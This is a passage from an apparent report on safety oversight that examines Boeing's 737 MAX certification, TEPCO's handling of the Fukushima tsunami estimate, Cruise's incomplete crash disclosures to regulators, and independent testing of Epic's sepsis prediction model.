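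In January 2019, Boeing was still arguing that MCAS required only printed training material. On March 1, the FAA warned that this might not be enough. Flight 302 crashed nine days later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. That December, Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told congressional staff that he was unfamiliar with the details of the estimate of 15 crashes.

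### The case for delegation

Aircraft have become so complex that no regulator could employ enough specialists to check every part, and the people who designed a system usually understand it best. For these reasons, aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification tasks for their own aircraft. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US airlines fell by 95% over two decades, and from 2010 to 2018 those airlines had one passenger fatality. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective but recommended improvements.

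This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but it is weaker evidence that delegation made flying safe, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved. Most planes in service were certified before the FAA fully implemented its new program in 2009, so their safety is weak evidence for that program. Two major Boeing designs that went through it were the 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after battery fires, and the MAX.

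A month before the MAX's certification, three unions that represent FAA staff wrote that expecting a company with large financial incentives always to make the right finding "contradicts human nature". They also doubted that audits months or years later would catch the company's mistakes.

The MAX case partly supports both defenders and critics of delegation. Boeing's employees had the expertise that defenders credit them with, since they asked about the single sensor and the repeated activation years before the crashes. Their concerns did not reach the FAA because Boeing controlled their careers and most of their contact with the agency. Hiring more FAA engineers would help, but so would changing who appoints and protects the people doing the checking. Who pays them also matters, as an experiment with auditors in India shows.

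### The 2020 reform and what followed

Congress changed some of these arrangements in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can alter a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the representatives companies choose. Representatives may contact the agency directly, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The law left delegation in place, and manufacturers still pay the representatives.

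In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the panel also found that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs, and that many employees did not understand the company's new safety procedures. This is modest evidence of improvement, drawn from interviews and documents rather than the safety record of planes certified under the new rules.

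On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its workers, and criticized the FAA's inspections. This was a production failure, so it does not show whether the reform improved design certification, but it does suggest that production pressure at Boeing continued after the crashes. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the same factory, had urged its management to stop the production line because of safety problems. He testified that when he said the military would stop in that situation, the general manager replied that the military was not a profit-making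 organization.

The accident also revived the criminal case. In January 2021 Boeing had avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Most of this was compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, roughly what Boeing might have owed Southwest alone if the FAA had required simulator training. The grounding cost Boeing many times more. A company that expected the crashes would not have taken that risk to save on training, which suggests that Boeing's managers, like NASA's, believed their product was safe.

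In May 2024 the government told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program (Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, but the victims' families objected, and their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) called the account agreed between Boeing and the government "limited". The judge rejected the plea deal that December. The government then offered an agreement without a conviction, which Boeing (2025) disclosed to investors in May 2025. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he criticized the new agreement for doing too little to hold Boeing accountable.

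Boeing's employees still certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In 2025 the agency renewed the company's authorization for three years. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual MAX planes before delivery, a task the agency had taken over in 2019. Boeing and the FAA now issue them in alternate weeks.

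## Fukushima: a regulator that deferred to the nuclear industry

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the electricity companies for much of its technical knowledge. In 2008 one of those companies, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood on ground 10 meters above sea level. TEPCO had not strengthened the plant's defenses by March 11, 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami across the site. The water knocked out power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

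Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, NAIIC, to find out why. The commission's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), calls the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The government held its own inquiry, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a report in 2015. All three found that Japan had prepared badly for a tsunami, but they gave different explanations. Much of the evidence about TEPCO's decision emerged only in later trials.

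### Promotion and regulation in one ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and officials moved between promoting and regulating nuclear power during their careers. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's investigation of the accident (NAIIC), wrote that after the oil shocks of the 1970s, government and business both embraced nuclear power as a way to secure the country's energy supply. A government that wants a technology to succeed, as the US government does with AI, has reason to be uncomfortable when its own safety agency finds a problem. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines. The IAEA found that it was not fully clear which organization could issue binding safety instructions without delay.

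The regulators left tsunami standards largely to others. In 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating the highest tsunami a plant might face. The Associated Press (2011) reported that 22 of the committee's 35 members had strong ties to the nuclear industry. The society defended the method as objective and scientific. The government's Investigation Committee noted in its interim findings that the method counted only tsunamis with fairly reliable historical records. TEPCO used the method to raise its estimate for Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 to 5.7 meters and sent the result to NISA, which made no particular comment. The Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guide from 2001 to 2006 without a tsunami specialist on the subcommittee.

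NISA knew that a larger wave would be dangerous. After the revised guide came out in 2006, NISA asked utilities to recheck their plants. By TEPCO's account, NISA told the utilities that a tsunami above the calculated height could disable emergency seawater pumps and damage reactor cores, and asked them to inform their top managers. But NISA gave this warning orally and accepted the civil engineers' method as adequate.

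### The 15.7-meter estimate

In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters had forecast that a magnitude-8 earthquake could cause a major tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. This conflicted with the industry's assumption, based on the civil engineers' method, that there would be none there. Okuyama (2026) recounts in *TEPCO and its governance* that TEPCO's tsunami specialists decided around December 2007 that they would have to use this forecast in the recheck.

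A TEPCO subsidiary made the calculation in the spring of 2008, using a model of an 1896 earthquake further north with the source moved to the sea off Fukushima. TEPCO made a separate calculation from a model of the Jogan tsunami, which struck northeastern Japan in 869.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Wave at a nearby port after Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 m | Used it in the original design |
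| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | Adopted it as the new assumption |
| 2008 | Model of the Jogan tsunami | More than 9 m | Considered the model unfinished |
| 2008 | 1896 earthquake, moved to the sea off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m | Asked for more research |
| March 11, 2011 | Measured near the reactor buildings | 11.5–15.5 m | |

The specialists began to study a breakwater and a seawall, but their managers resisted. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's second-ranking manager, later told prosecutors he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to prepare for such a wave. He admitted there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the specialists. Masao Yoshida, the department's head, described himself as "almost an amateur" on the subject.

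On July 31, 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast and to keep the existing tsunami assumption until the study was finished. Makoto Takao, who managed the specialists, testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, regarded the decision as "buying time". Another specialist, Toshimichi Kaneto, expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible and TEPCO to build defenses a little later. At his trial, Muto denied putting the problem off.

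Asking outside experts to review a doubtful forecast was reasonable in itself, but it made it harder to take precautions in the meantime. In 2009 the specialists proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami defenses. The manager of another group asked Sakai whether he could really expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem with "an undetermined tsunami water level", and Sakai had to agree that he could not. The level was undetermined because TEPCO had postponed the decision a year earlier.

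The specialists also had little standing in a division dominated by reactor engineers. They apparently had only two chances to discuss tsunamis with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could meet managers in the smoking room.

NISA had other warnings. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, asked a regulatory panel why it had not considered the Jogan tsunami. According to an August 2011 newspaper report, *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*, TEPCO told a NISA official a few months later that a tsunami could exceed 6 meters, and the official did not ask for any preventive measures. TEPCO gave NISA the results of the larger calculation in writing only at a meeting on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster. The official who had called the meeting remembered it as polite and perfunctory, lasting 30 or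 40 minutes. The newspaper reported that NISA told TEPCO to take appropriate measures, but TEPCO denied receiving any such instruction.

### The cost of admitting a new risk

NAIIC concluded that TEPCO resisted new safety rules because they could interrupt its plants' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. Residents near Japanese nuclear plants had been suing for decades to stop reactors or cancel their licenses. If TEPCO had accepted the 15.7-meter tsunami estimate, plaintiffs could have quoted it as an admission that the plant was less safe than TEPCO had promised. Local officials could have asked why the reactors should run while the company built a seawall. TEPCO knew what a shutdown cost, because an earthquake in July 2007 had stopped all seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and the company lost money that year.

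NISA had a similar problem, since it had vouched for the same plants. The Investigation Committee described a paradox in which people take an effort to improve safety as "the negation of the past practices". A company can announce an improvement without embarrassment if it has promised only to keep reducing the danger, but not if it has promised complete safety. Each assurance therefore made the next piece of bad news harder to admit, even for people who had believed the assurance when they gave it.

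TEPCO's conduct just before the disaster fits this explanation. On March 3, 2011, its staff met officials who were preparing a new edition of the government's earthquake forecast. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima. TEPCO's representatives asked for different wording. They said they did not mean to deny the science but worried that people would quote the text to their own advantage. Five days later, a revised draft included a statement that there was not enough data to tell whether earthquakes like Jogan had recurred.

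The same concern persisted after the meltdowns. In June 2012 TEPCO reported that its employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. Takafumi Anegawa, a TEPCO engineer who found this report inadequate, began work on a more critical one. Okuyama writes that the corporate affairs and planning departments fiercely opposed it, because admitting that people were partly to blame would "sell out" former managers who might be sued. TEPCO published Anegawa's report in 2013, but the report still left out how managers had overruled the tsunami specialists.

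These episodes are good evidence of the incentive in 2011 and 2012, but weaker evidence of why Muto acted as he did in 2008. He and his colleagues may simply not have believed the number. The IAEA's report emphasized a widespread assumption in Japan that such a severe accident was unthinkable, and the government inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) refers to a "myth of safety" that operators and officials shared. As with NASA's managers, sincere belief is hard to separate from self-interest, because everyone who held the belief benefited from it.

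### The finding of capture and its critics

NAIIC attributed the accident to collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called their relationship regulatory capture. In its account, TEPCO fought new rules through the industry's federation and drew out negotiations, and the regulators gave way. The government's inquiry put more weight on NISA's limited capacity, describing an agency that had too few staff and failed to keep up with new research. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency with few experts of its own must rely on the industry's. More staff would ease the shortage of expertise, but an agency that answers to a ministry promoting nuclear power would still be under pressure to go along with the industry.

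The evidence for capture is strongest on the general rules, where the industry's influence is well documented, and weaker on the 15.7-meter estimate. TEPCO did not give NISA that figure until the last week before the accident, so NISA could hardly have acted on it. Until then, the problem was TEPCO's silence. NISA's own failure was to require nothing in response to other warnings it knew about.

Critics object that the science was unsettled. TEPCO called the 2008 calculation a voluntary trial "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. In 2003 the earthquake research headquarters rated its own confidence in the forecast as fairly low. Nobuo Shuto, the chief architect of the civil engineers' method, replied "The honest truth is: We just don't know" to those who said the method had underestimated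 the danger.

But uncertainty did not justify leaving the plant as it was. The forecast gave about a 6% chance of such an earthquake in any one stretch of the trench within 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. Even if TEPCO had thought the forecast only 10% likely to be right, the chance would have been about 1 in 5,000 per year, twice the 1 in 10,000 that the Nuclear Safety Commission had proposed as a target for severe core damage from all causes. This comparison overstates the danger somewhat, because not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant, but the Investigation Committee agreed that uncertainty about tsunamis called for precautions.

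The estimate looks better in hindsight than it was. The 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one in TEPCO's calculation, so the close match in tsunami height was partly luck, and people tend to forget alarming forecasts that never come true. This objection is weaker against the specialists' case for seawalls, which they made three years before the tsunami.

In his message to foreign readers, Kurokawa called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains behavior, nobody has to take responsibility. The evidence from the trials supports Curtis, since people in the same company and culture disagreed about the tsunami, and particular managers chose which view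 to follow. Okuyama draws a parallel with Morton Thiokol, where American managers also overruled their engineers.

### What the courts decided

Prosecutors collected the specialists' accounts in 2012 and 2013 but declined to charge anyone. A panel of citizens overruled them and forced a trial of Muto and two other former executives, Tsunehisa Katsumata and Ichiro Takekuro. The public learned the details only because of this trial, at which TEPCO's engineers testified.

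The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three executives in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. The courts held that the forecast was not reliable enough for them to have foreseen a tsunami above 10 meters and shut down the plant. In March 2025, after Katsumata had died, the Supreme Court let the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro stand.

TEPCO's shareholders brought a civil case, in which the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same evidence. In 2022 it found the forecast credible enough to require action and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed this judgment in June 2025, again because it thought the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

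The Supreme Court also ruled in 2022 that the state did not owe damages to evacuees, but on other grounds. It reasoned that a seawall based on the 2008 calculation would not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came over a wider front. One of the four justices dissented. Other precautions were possible besides a seawall. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, put much of the blame on the placement of backup generators where a tsunami could reach them.

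These rulings settle legal liability, which is a narrower question than whether TEPCO assessed the risk honestly. A manager can set aside an estimate because it is inconvenient and still be innocent of criminal negligence. The rulings do mean that personal liability is a weak deterrent when the science is uncertain, which is when deferring a decision is easiest to defend.

### A new regulator

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. Five commissioners run the NRA, which sits under the environment ministry. The law restricts its staff's return to agencies that promote nuclear power. Utilities must meet the NRA's stricter standards before restarting their reactors. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 15 had resumed operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for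 Hamaoka units* (2026).

The NRA has been willing to refuse a restart. In November 2024 it did so for the first time, rejecting the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Its reviewers had earlier found that the plant's operator had rewritten descriptions of rock samples. The NRA faced a harder test at Hamaoka, a plant that Chubu Electric Power runs where seismologists expect a very large earthquake.

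Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there, and had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. It told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found employees had picked the wave they wanted, then chosen the other 19 to make it look average. This method can make almost any wave look representative. The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments it had doubts about.

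The NRA approved Chubu's estimate in September 2023 and learned from a whistleblower in February 2025 that the company might have used different data, an NRA official told AFP. The reviewers had relied on Chubu's description of its own method, much as NISA had relied on TEPCO. They might have caught the trick if they had asked for every wave Chubu had generated or run the calculations themselves.

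The lawyers' committee found that the falsification at Chubu began in 2012 at the latest and that staff felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart, World Nuclear News reported. Whistleblowers complained inside the company in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. Fukushima's managers had set aside an alarming estimate from their engineers, whereas at Hamaoka the pressure over the restart affected the estimate itself, so the regulator received a reassuring figure that gave it no apparent reason for doubt.

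Once it had the tip, the NRA acted much more firmly than NISA had. Nippon.com's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that the NRA questioned Chubu from May 2025 and kept the case confidential, partly to protect the whistleblower. Chubu confirmed the misconduct that December and announced it in January 2026. The NRA then suspended its review and inspected the company. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that the NRA found Chubu had overwritten data even after the investigation began. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said, "I feel there was malicious intent," according to Nuclear Engineering International.

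The NRA did this while the government wanted more nuclear power. *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government had been speeding up reactor restarts because of rising energy costs and pressure to cut carbon emissions. In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications. On December 9 the NRA's commissioners voted unanimously to withhold safety reviews of Hamaoka even if Chubu reapplies, according to *Hamaoka N-Plant Safety Screenings Could Face Lengthy Delay* (2026). Their preliminary assessment put the falsification in the most serious of four violation categories, and their staff proposed another 1,000 to 2,000 hours of investigation.

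## Cruise's robotaxi: what the company told regulators after a crash

Chubu Electric gave its regulator a false account of its method. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company in San Francisco, gave a federal regulator accurate video of a crash within a day but left the worst part of the crash out of its written report.

General Motors owned about 79% of Cruise, which began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated the service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, required Cruise to report crashes. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the company had to explain this to all three agencies.

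Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the crash. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the CPUC. The report documents internal messages in unusual detail, but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

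### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise also hired, thought that a human driver in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit her too.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put. Cruise's software wrongly located the woman beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped again only because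 its sensors detected one wheel turning differently from the others.

### What Cruise knew before its briefings

The first news reports blamed Cruise's car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed otherwise, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team did not yet know that this was false.

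Other evidence was already reaching the company. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and his photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. A full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise was notified until 6:28. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman underneath, and he posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

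Cruise's senior leaders decided not to correct the public statement. One employee described them as leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Cruise kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop, and kept showing them a clip that ended before the dragging. The statement was an honest error at midnight, but by 7 a.m. senior communications staff knew it was wrong, so repeating it was deception.

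Around midday, safety staff and engineers also asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, thought the data did not justify grounding them. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks.

### What each regulator saw and heard

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at their October 3 briefings and wait for questions. Several later explained that "the video speaks for itself".

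| Audience | What Cruise showed on October 3 | What Cruise said about the dragging that day | When Cruise supplied the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Full video, which cut out before the car moved again | Nothing | October 3, after the meeting |
| DMV | Disputed | Nothing explicit | October 13 |
| CPUC | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Nothing | October 19 |
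| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked | Shown at the meeting |

Before the NHTSA meeting, according to Cruise's notes, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection faltered, and the officials didn't see that part of the video. They didn't ask about the movement, and Cruise's team didn't mention it. Afterward, company lawyer Andrew Rubenstein wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the full version. Cruise sent the video at 1:40 p.m.

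DMV officials remembered a video that ended when the car first stopped. All but one of Cruise's participants said Wood had played the full version, though with glitches, and a forensic search of his computer did not settle which version he had played. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to, but called the dispute "beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. Cruise's head of government affairs had also left the dragging out of a summary he emailed to the DMV's director that morning. The DMV learned of it from another government agency.

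The video played properly at the last briefing, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. The officials noticed the car move, asked to see the video again, and asked whether the woman was underneath, and Cruise's staff said she was. Two of the company's four representatives had never seen the video before, and one described the moment as a "jolt of lightning".

A clear video could therefore inform people who didn't know what to look for. But officials needed a good connection and had to be watching the right one of nine small images. Some Cruise employees recalled DMV officials looking away in shock after the first collision. Cruise could have avoided these problems by saying in one sentence that the car had dragged the woman. Its silence about the dragging at the NHTSA meeting is especially hard to defend, because at least one of its lawyers realized that the officials had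 missed it.

### Misjudgment or concealment?

On its reporting form, NHTSA asks for a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left its first report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft to Fenrick and Rubenstein, who did know. Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video. In its second report, about a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. It did not include the fact that the car had pulled the woman forward until its third report, on November 3, after General Motors urged it to.

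Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, poor coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument for this finding is that hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense when Cruise had given NHTSA the video and shown it to city officials the same day.

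Some evidence also counts against this charitable account. Employees told the firm they had heard that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". This is hearsay, and relief does not prove that anyone planned the omission. But if the story is accurate, someone knew the DMV had missed an important fact and did not point it out. Cruise also had something to lose, since the DMV's director was visiting its offices that day for a meeting originally scheduled to discuss expanding its fleet. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about those at General Motors.

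In November 2024 the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This is formally compatible with Cruise's own summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, which limited the finding about intent to the oral briefings, because the criminal charge concerned the written report. No trial tested the charge, and companies sometimes accept charges to end a case, but the admission makes it harder to treat the written omission as a mistake.

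### The fines and the lost permit

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which also required two years of reports on its operations, software changes and traffic violations. The criminal fine was $500,000, and Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a third case. The three sums total just over $2 million.

NHTSA may have had little room to seek a larger penalty. The law treats each day that a company fails to make a required disclosure as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty per violation is now $27,874. Cruise corrected its first report after 31 days and its second after 23, so the maximum at that rate would be about $1.5 million.

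The commercial losses were far larger. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. It recalled 950 vehicles in November to correct the software and cut 24% of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company, and Cruise no longer runs a taxi service. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand the service in a competitive market, so the crash was at most one reason among several.

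A company would worry much more about losing its permit than about the fines, but the threat of losing a permit does not clearly reward candor. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on two grounds: the car had behaved dangerously, and Cruise had failed to disclose it. Prompt disclosure would have removed the second ground but given the DMV evidence for the first. An executive might have hoped that silence would save the permit, even though discovery would make matters worse. The fines punished only the omission, so they gave a clearer reason to be candid, but they were tiny compared with the value of the business. A regulator could strengthen this incentive by treating a company that promptly reports a fault much more leniently than one that omits it.

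### The federal crash-reporting order

The rule Cruise broke dates from June 2021, when NHTSA ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but need an attentive human. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting requirements, which took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly, including those with more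 than $1,000 of damage.

The earlier version required a first report within one day and an update on the tenth day. Companies now must update a report only when they receive materially new information. The longer deadline might have given Cruise's paralegal time to learn about the dragging, but a company that leaves out something it already knows no longer has a fixed date for revisiting its report. The amendment also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports objected that NHTSA should strengthen the program instead of scaling it back.

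NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds this information while its chief counsel considers a properly filed claim. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative. If it had done so and claimed confidentiality, NHTSA would have had a full account, but the public file might have shown only that the car had hit a pedestrian.

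The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA had announced, according to Mondaq, that it would propose a permanent rule, but in May 2026 the agency was still only planning one. Federal agencies also need approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this, and NHTSA's latest three-year approval dated from March 2023. NHTSA sought an extension in March 2026, but by May it was asking for a reinstatement, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Companies are not obliged to respond to a request that lacks valid approval, although NHTSA's public files continued through May 15.

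In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and rejected requests for independent verification of the reports. It argued that verification would delay early warnings, and that it already compares reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints. This argument is reasonable for a first report, which a company may have to file before it knows much, but less convincing for later reports, because outside sources might not reveal what a car did in the seconds after an impact. NHTSA discovered Cruise's omission by watching the company's video.

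The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the public files alone. A company with many crashes may have more cars on the road. Robotaxi companies decide how much of this missing information to publish. Since 2024, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has published its driverless mileage and its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox have also generally left their crash narratives public. Tesla, which began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, claimed confidentiality for the narratives in its 2025 reports. Readers could see that a Tesla robotaxi had crashed that year, and roughly how badly, but not Tesla's account of what the car had done.

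## AI in hospitals, power and water: what operators can find out

Cruise operated its own cars, so its engineers could work out within hours what a car had done. Hospitals and utilities usually buy their AI from a supplier. They can see how it behaves with their own patients or equipment, but they usually learn about its weaknesses only if a contract or law requires the supplier to disclose them or someone independent tests the product. A model for predicting sepsis is one well-documented example.

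### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hospitals want to detect it quickly because early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a thorough test.

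Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the study in June 2021.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

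The AUC describes only how well a model ranks patients. A hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert in 83% of hospitalizations without sepsis. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions called this performance "less than stellar". The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Clinicians had also begun treating many of the patients it caught. The model flagged 183 sepsis cases, 7% of the total, that clinicians had not treated promptly.

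MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which confuses the AUC with the share of correct answers. That share was about 80%. A model that never raised an alert would have done better, at about 93%, because most patients do not get sepsis. A hospital that sees only one summary figure can easily misjudge what it is buying.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported that Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But he said that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

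The model also treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could look accurate by relying on the doctor's judgment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions both the antibiotics and the billing codes as possible reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's.

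All of this could be honest error, but hospitals could not have discovered the problem from Epic's headline figure. They needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis, or to test the model on their own patients, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. The news outlet STAT reported in 2021 that Epic gave hospitals financial rewards for adopting its algorithms. The rewards gave the customers best placed to find the fault a reason to install the model even without testing it, though STAT's report doesn't show that any hospital skipped a test for the money.

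### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version learns from each hospital's own data and predicts sepsis as doctors define it. Wong and colleagues published the first large outside test in February 2026. They studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, where the new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently.

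| Version | Who measured it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| First | Outside researchers at several hospitals | 0.47–0.83 |
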